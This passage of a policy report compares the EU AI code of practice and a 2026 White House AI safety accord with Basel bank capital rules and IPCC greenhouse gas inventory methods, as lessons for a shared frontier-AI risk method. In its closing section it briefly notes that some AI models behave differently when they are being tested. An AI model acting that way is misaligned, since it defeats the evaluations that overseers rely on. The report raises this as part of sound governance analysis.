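Developers must reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months and generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. Each update must include a version number and a list of changes.

The safety chapter sets no schedule for its own review. The March 2025 draft had an appendix of recommendations to the AI Office on reviewing the code, but the final chapter omits it. Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A taskforce can settle what a phrase means in practice without changing the phrase, and most of the updating may happen this way.

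The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025 and does not appear to have replaced it. In the 17 months since, AI time horizons would have doubled 4.7 times at METR's latest pace, a 26-fold increase. That growth is a less serious problem for the code than it would be for a list of tests, because the code relies on the state of the art, but parts of the text will still age. For example, the code counts models that were on the market before July 2025 as possible reference points for safety, and those models are now far behind the frontier.

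### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the US accord at the end of September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The administration's task force and the companies' leaders agreed the first deadlines on 3 December.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls in place and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

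The companies appear to write the standards. Each company commits to having internal standards in place, and the list of deadlines doesn't assign the writing to any government body. NIST, which wrote the draft behind the Network's guidance, would have been an obvious candidate. "Minimum" therefore seems to mean the least that a company will accept from itself, so there could be six different minimums.

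This limits what the audits can show. Suppose one company's standard requires a person to watch every test of a hacking agent, while another's requires staff to read the logs once a week. Each auditor could truthfully report full compliance, and a reader who saw only the two verdicts would think the companies were equally careful.

Auditors have noticed a related problem. The accord leaves open who audits the auditors, which Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls a "giant loophole". Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both work for firms that sell audits, so stricter rules might well bring them business, but the point is still a good one. The EU code at least defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence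 on the developer.

According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force. If it does, the standards that companies write for themselves in January could become the starting point for the law, so companies have a reason to write them cautiously.

### Which developers accepted which rules

| Developer | EU safety chapter | White House accord |
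|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed |
| xAI (owned by SpaceX) | Signed, but not the other two chapters | Signed by SpaceX |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| Nvidia | Not on the list | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Not a signatory |
| Amazon | Signed | Not a signatory |
| Mistral | Signed | Not a signatory |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | Not signed | Not signatories |

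Meta refused the code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). It accepted the American accord, which has no penalties and apparently lets Meta write its own standards. A company that refuses the code must still comply with the Act and prove its compliance in some other way. The AI Office could then receive Meta's evidence in a different form from other companies' evidence, which would make it harder to compare even inside the EU.

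Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. A government that resents the rules is unlikely to adopt them at home, so whether the EU's method becomes the common one depends mainly on the companies.

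### Two authors and a translation

The arguments for having one jurisdiction write the rules are speed and enforcement, and the EU's record partly supports them. The code came out about 11 months after the Act entered into force in August 2024, whereas the Network needed 20 months for a much narrower document. But the Commission did not get its enforcement powers until more than a year after the code came out, two years after the Act entered into force. The White House is moving faster, with standards due about four months after the signing, partly because it has not tried to get six companies to agree on one standard.

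The argument against relying on one jurisdiction's rules is that other large markets can write their own methods. A developer might then have to satisfy an EU rule that counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds and an American rule that allows only one attempt. Neither the EU nor the US has set such a rule, but nothing in the code or the accord would stop them from setting different ones.

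One reply is that an international body could show which requirements in one method correspond to which in the other. For scoring, this works if developers keep the result of every attempt. The agent described earlier had mixed results on a third of its tasks. An evaluator could use the same logs to calculate its score as 50% under the American rule and 66% under the European one, so the developer would need to run the tests only once.

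A shared reference text becomes more useful as more governments write their own methods. Two methods need only one direct mapping, but five would need ten, one for each pair. If each government instead mapped its method onto a common text, five mappings would be enough, and revising one method would mean updating one mapping instead of four. The Network is a plausible body to maintain this text because both CAISI and the EU's AI Office are members. The code also allows for such a role, since developers may be able to rely on international standards where these cover the same ground, and the AI Office can endorse the Network as a source of information on risks.

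METR (2025) published a sample safety framework that marks which passages come from which measures of the EU code, so a company can see where each duty appears in its own document. This illustrates part of the work of mapping the code to the US accord, but it does not connect the code to American rules. A full mapping would be premature, since the companies' standards are not due until the end of January.

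Mapping can explain precisely why the two governments disagree, but even with better records it cannot resolve the disagreement. If both set the danger threshold at 60%, the agent in the example is above the threshold in the EU and below it in the US. One government would have to change its rule for the two to agree.

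## Two older cases: bank capital rules and greenhouse gas inventories

Bank supervisors and climate negotiators have spent decades maintaining shared methods for calculating how much capital a bank needs and how much greenhouse gas a country emits. Central banks and supervisors maintain the banking method through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The IPCC, best known for its reviews of climate science, maintains the method for emissions.

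### How a bank measures its own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under the Basel rules, riskier assets require more capital. The bank multiplies the value of each asset by a risk weight and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets. Suppose government bonds have a weight of 0% and company loans 100%. A bank with $50 million of each has risk-weighted assets of $50 million. The basic minimum is 8% of that figure, so the bank needs at least $4 million of capital.

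The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, publishes the rules. They give banks two ways to find the weights for loans. In the standardised approach, the Committee fixes the weights, sometimes based on outside credit ratings. In the second, a bank uses its own models, with its supervisor's permission, to estimate how likely each borrower is to default and how much of the loan the bank would then lose.

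With a good internal model, a bank can distinguish a safe company from a risky one even where the standard table gives both the same weight. But a bank that estimates a lower risk needs less capital, so it benefits from optimistic estimates. AI developers are in a similar position when their own test results determine whether they may release a model.

### Thirty-two banks, the same borrowers

By the peak of the 2008 financial crisis, many people had lost faith in the capital ratios that banks reported, according to the Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017). Two banks with the same ratio might be equally safe, or one might be using a model that gave lower estimates of risk. To find out which, the Committee had banks assess the same assets, much as the AI institutes later tested the same AI model in several laboratories.

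The Basel Committee first studied trading portfolios. In January 2013 it published an exercise in which 15 international banks calculated the risk of hypothetical test portfolios. *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2013) describes the exercise. A larger study of loans followed in July, using supervisors' data on more than 100 major banks. For this study, 32 of those banks also supplied their risk estimates for a benchmark portfolio of governments, banks and companies. *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) summarises the results.

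Most of the variation in average risk weights across banks was legitimate, because the banks held different assets, but a material part came from differences in bank and supervisory practices. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, these differences could move the reported ratio by up to 2 percentage points in either direction, though the effect was smaller for most banks. With capital of 10, a ratio of 12% implies risk-weighted assets of 83 and a ratio of 8% implies 125, so at the extremes one bank's method could produce a total 50% higher than another's for the same assets.

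The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were. One bank might put two companies' chances of default at 0.1% and 0.2%, and another at 0.2% and 0.4%. The order is the same, but the second bank needs more capital. If this pattern holds for frontier AI, developers could agree on which of two models is more dangerous and still disagree on whether either has crossed a threshold. A keeper that checked only whether developers ranked models in the same order would miss that disagreement.

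Estimates varied least for companies and most for governments. The Committee suggested that scarce data may be one reason, since borrowers like those in the benchmark seldom default. Suppose two banks each lend to 1,000 borrowers whose true chance of default is 0.1% a year. Each bank has a 37% chance of seeing no defaults in a year and a 26% chance of seeing two or more. A bank that saw none could reasonably conclude that the risk is close to zero, while a bank that saw two could conclude that it is 0.2%.

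The exercise measured how much the banks disagreed, but they could have agreed and still all been too optimistic. Its great advantage over the AI institutes' tests was that supervisors already had legal authority over the banks and could see data that outsiders could not.

### The 72.5% floor

The central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Committee agreed a remedy in December 2017, called the output floor. It prevents a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give, according to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms*. Bundesbank's *Basel III reform* notes that the level of the floor was the last outstanding issue in the negotiations.

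Suppose the standardised approach gives 100 and a bank's model gives 60. The bank must use 72.5, so at 8% its required capital rises from 4.8 to 5.8. The table adds two other banks for which the standardised approach also gives 100.

| Internal model's result | Capital without the floor | Result after the floor | Capital with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.0 | 72.5 | 5.8 |
| 60 | 4.8 | 72.5 | 5.8 |
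| 80 | 6.4 | 80 | 6.4 |

Without the floor, the most cautious bank needs 60% more capital than the least cautious one. The floor reduces that difference to 10%, but it also makes the banks at 50 and 60 look identical, even if the first holds safer loans. Banks must therefore also publish their standardised figures, so that outsiders can compare them all on the same basis.

The floor applies to a bank's total, not to each part of its business. Suppose the standardised approach gives 100 for mortgages and 100 for company loans, which makes the floor 145. If the bank's models give 40 for mortgages and 110 for company loans, its total is 150, so the floor has no effect even if the mortgage figure is doubtful.

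A similar rule for frontier AI would require every developer to run the same fixed set of tests, and would limit how far the developer's own analysis could reduce the result. For instance, a company might calculate that its safeguards remove 90% of the risk that a model helps criminals. Under a 72.5% floor, it could count a reduction of at most 27.5%. But the rule would need a standard estimate that measures risk, and none exists for AI. Test scores can't fill that role, because reducing a model's score on a hacking test to 72.5% of the original doesn't mean that 72.5% of the danger remains.

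### Agreed in 2017, unfinished in 2026

The floor was due to take effect in January 2022 and reach its full level over five years. In March 2020 the governors moved the start to January 2023. The Basel Committee (2025) reported that by the end of September 2025 the floor and the new rules for loans were in effect in around 80% of its 27 member jurisdictions, but the new rules for trading were in effect in only about 40%. In March 2026, the Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) reported that about 75% of members had implemented the outstanding reforms or were about to.

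Some of the most important members have yet to put the full package in place. In 2025 Britain postponed its start to January 2027, and the European Union, which had applied most of the package, postponed the trading rules to the same date. Canada had introduced the floor early but paused further increases indefinitely in February 2025. According to Investment Executive, its regulator cited uncertainty about when other jurisdictions would finish and promised banks at least two years' notice before resuming the increases.

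American regulators first tried to go well beyond the international text. Their 2023 proposal would have raised capital requirements significantly, but it failed after opposition from Congress, the banking industry and some of the Federal Reserve's own governors, as Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) recounts. In March 2026 the regulators proposed a version that would modestly reduce the capital in the banking system, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026). In May, Bautzer and Wilkes's *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026) reported that this version had no implementation deadline. At the start of December the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize the rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB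 Surcharge Framework*.

The proposal restricts banks' use of their own models more than the Basel text does in some ways and less in others. Under the plan set out in the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), the largest American banks would have to use a single calculation, without their own models for loans or for operational risks such as fraud. This would make these banks easier to compare with each other than the international rules require. But they could still use models for trading risk, and Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* notes that the 72.5% floor would not apply. If the bank in the worked example held only trading assets, it would need capital of 5.8 under the Basel text and 4.8 under the American proposal.

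### Whether the Basel method became more comparable

Nobody can yet tell whether the reforms made banks' risk figures more consistent. The Basel Committee says it can check only after members have fully implemented the changes. More than 13 years have passed since the exercise with 32 banks, and the Committee's timetable for assessing members' versions of the rules extends to 2030.

There is better evidence that the Committee made national rules more alike. It reviews each member's rules against the agreed text and publishes the result. The Basel Committee's *Progress report on Basel III implementation* states that reviewed members promptly corrected the problems found, and it credits the reviews with producing stronger regulations than members would otherwise have had. The Committee was judging its own programme, but outsiders can verify corrections to published rules. The AI institutes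 could copy this procedure with little effort by comparing each member's testing instructions with the Network's guidance.

The least willing member does not seem to have determined the text. The clearest failure to agree was on loans to governments, where the 2013 exercise had found the widest spread. After nearly three years of talks, the Committee kept those rules unchanged because a majority of members did not want to change them, according to BBVA Research's *Watch Basel IV* (2017). With a majority opposed, a four-fifths vote would not have produced a stricter rule either. Agreement probably failed in part because governments were judging the riskiness of their own debt.

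Reluctance has mattered more since 2017. The Committee's decisions have no legal force, so a government that dislikes a rule can agree to it in Basel and then delay it at home. One member's delay also gives others a reason to wait, and Canada delayed after its regulator looked at what other countries were doing. Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* warns that other jurisdictions may relax their rules in response to the American proposal. The pressure to delay or weaken rules comes from large financial centres, whose banks compete with everyone else's, and much less from the least ambitious of the 27. A shared method for frontier AI would face the same pressure from the United States and China.

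The Basel standards are minimums, so members can exceed them. The 2023 American proposal shows that this freedom is real but fragile, because domestic banks can argue that foreign rivals face lighter rules.

### Three tiers for counting emissions

Few countries can measure most of their greenhouse gas emissions directly, so they estimate them, usually by multiplying the amount of an activity (tonnes of coal burned, number of cows) by an emission factor. The IPCC's inventory guidelines offer up to three tiers of method for each source. Tier 1 uses default factors from the guidelines. Tier 2 uses the same kind of calculation with a country's own data, and Tier 3 uses detailed national models or direct measurements.

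Cattle, for example, produce methane as they digest food. In the 2006 guidelines, the Tier 1 factor for a dairy cow in Western Europe is 117 kg of methane a year. A country with a million dairy cows would report 117,000 tonnes.

At Tier 2, the country works out how much energy its cows eat and what share of it they turn into methane. The annual emissions per cow, in kilograms, are

energy eaten per day × share lost as methane × 365 / 55.65

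where 55.65 is the energy in a kilogram of methane, in megajoules. Suppose the country finds that its cows eat 320 megajoules a day, and uses the guidelines' default share of 6.5%. The result is 136 kg per cow, or about 136,000 tonnes for the herd, which is 17% more than at Tier 1.

Two countries on different tiers can therefore report different emissions for identical herds. The guidelines allow this because Tier 2 is more accurate. They give an uncertainty of 30% to 50% in either direction for the Tier 1 factor and about 20% for Tier 2.

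A country could be tempted to choose whichever tier gives the lower number. To limit this, the guidelines have it identify its key categories, the sources that matter most to its total or trend. The country lists its sources from largest to smallest until they account for 95% of emissions. It should use Tier 2 or 3 for these unless it lacks the resources, in which case it has to explain why.

Ambitious countries also have a reason to move up, because a higher tier gives them credit for progress that the default method cannot detect. If farmers in the example changed their cows' feed and cut the share lost as methane from 6.5% to 5.5%, emissions would fall by about 21,000 tonnes. At Tier 2, the country would report the fall once it had evidence for the new share. At Tier 1, it would keep reporting 117,000 tonnes until it had fewer cows. This credit is a different motive from the one in the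 theory of optional tiers, where governments join the higher tier because they want strictness for its own sake.

A keeper of AI risk methods could offer developers a similar bargain. By default, developers might have to assume that a skilled attacker can get past a model's safeguards. A developer that wanted credit for its safeguards would have to test them by a more demanding method and submit the evidence.

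### Three texts and two approvals

Scientists draft the guidelines, experts and governments review them, and the IPCC's member governments accept them in a plenary session. In accepting them, governments go through a short overview one section at a time but do not negotiate the technical chapters line by line. The countries that belong to the climate treaties then decide separately whether to make the guidelines compulsory.

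| Text | Accepted by the IPCC | Use under the climate treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Revised 1996 guidelines | 1996 | Industrialised countries used them until the 2006 text replaced them |
| 2006 guidelines | 2006 | Compulsory for industrialised countries from 2015, and for reports under the Paris Agreement, the first of which were due by the end of 2024 |
| 2019 refinement | 2019 | Voluntary |

The 2019 text updates and supplements the 2006 guidelines without replacing them. The long delays came mostly after the experts had finished their work. Nine years passed before the 2006 text became compulsory for industrialised countries, and about eighteen before it became the common basis for reports under the Paris Agreement. In the meantime, many countries chose to use better methods than the rules required.

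Reluctant governments therefore slowed the use of the method more than they weakened its content. Treaty members also made allowances for capacity. For example, developing countries that need flexibility may stop at 85% of emissions when they identify their key categories, and may report on three gases instead of seven. Other countries must still meet the full requirement. Similar concessions would suit a country with a small AI institute better than a developer of frontier models, which has the resources to apply the full method.

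The guidelines also set no limit on what a country may emit, which is the most contentious matter. Governments negotiate or announce their targets elsewhere. This separation helps explain why states with opposite views on climate policy could accept the same counting method, and it is an argument for having a keeper of AI risk methods specify tests while governments set thresholds.

### What the expert reviewers check

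Under the climate convention, teams of experts have reviewed each industrialised country's inventory since 2003. Governments nominate the experts, the convention's secretariat organises the teams, and nobody reviews their own country. The reviewers check that an inventory is transparent, accurate, complete, consistent over time and comparable with others. In practice they look for missing sources, ask why a country chose a certain emission factor, and check that it recalculated its figures for earlier years when it changed its method.

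The duty to recalculate prevents the kind of break in comparisons that METR faced when it changed its tasks. A country that moves from Tier 1 to Tier 2 also applies the new method to past years, so the 17% jump in the example doesn't look like a real rise in emissions. It can do this because it still has records of its past herds. For AI, the equivalent would be a legal duty to keep old models available for retesting.

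Reviewers mostly examine documents and calculations rather than measure emissions themselves. Their one strong cross-check is for carbon dioxide from fuel. A country adds up emissions from power stations, vehicles and other users, and separately estimates the total from its national supply of coal, oil and gas. A large gap means that at least one of the two totals is wrong. Methane has no such simple check, and aircraft and satellite measurements have at times shown much more of it over oil and gas fields than inventories implied. The 2019 refinement has more guidance on checking inventories against atmospheric measurements.

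The reviewers had more power under the Kyoto Protocol than they do under the Paris Agreement. Under Kyoto, they could replace an inadequate estimate with a deliberately cautious one if the country did not correct it. They cannot do this under Paris, which requires review to be non-punitive and to respect national sovereignty. More countries now report under common rules, but enforcement is weaker.

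Comparability has very likely improved, because countries now share definitions, units, tables and a common way of converting other gases into carbon dioxide equivalents. The size of the improvement is hard to establish because the climate convention does not appear to have run an exercise like Basel's, with several teams independently estimating one country's emissions. Without one, a reader cannot tell how much of the difference between two inventories comes from the teams that prepared them.

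### Where frontier AI differs

Both older methods depend on records that frontier AI lacks. Banks have seen many borrowers default, and scientists have measured methane from many cows. Nobody has observed a catastrophe of the kind frontier safety frameworks describe, and four years without one are weak evidence about its probability. If each year since late 2022, when chatbots came into wide use, counted as an independent trial with the same risk, the record would still be compatible at the 95% level with an annual risk of up to 53%. Few people believe the risk is that high, but they base this on theory and tests, not loss data. The banks disagreed most where defaults were rarest, so estimates of catastrophic AI risk could easily vary by far more than 50%.

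The things being measured are also less stable in AI. A kilogram of methane has the same energy content everywhere and in every decade, and cattle don't change their behaviour when their emissions are inspected, but some AI models behave differently when they are being tested. Banks are closer to AI, since they shift towards assets with low risk weights once they know the formula. But a supervisor can still read a loan contract after the bank has signed it, whereas the same AI model can become more dangerous when someone connects it to new tools. AI also has no counterpart to the fuel balance, because there is no total amount of danger to check the separate estimates against.

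The two older cases also rest more on legal duties than the arrangements for frontier AI do. A bank needs a licence, and its supervisor can inspect its books. Countries in the climate convention have to report under a treaty. The EU's law is the closest equivalent for frontier AI, but it covers only one market. Even in the older cases, duties don't guarantee that the rules will be followed. Basel's members missed the date they had committed to, and the United States left the Paris Agreement, which ended its obligation to follow the agreement's reporting rules.

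Pace is probably the greatest difference. The Basel Committee took 53 months, from 2013 to 2017, to get from its exercise with 32 banks to an agreed floor, and mortgages changed far less in that time than AI probably would. At METR's latest doubling time, AI time horizons would double almost 15 times over such a period. Even at the slower 2019–2025 pace, they would double about eight times, roughly a 300-fold increase. Neither trend can be extrapolated that far with confidence, but a test chosen at the start would almost certainly be useless by the end.

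The IPCC runs an emission factor database alongside its guidelines. Researchers can submit new factors at any time, and an editorial board decides which to include without waiting for governments to accept a new edition of the guidelines. Countries remain responsible for choosing factors that fit their circumstances. A keeper of AI risk methods could move faster by dividing its work in the same way, with a slowly changing text for definitions and reporting rules and a database of test tasks that specialists add and retire every few weeks. Developers would need less freedom than countries have, though, because if two companies could each pick their own tasks from the database, their results would again not be comparable.
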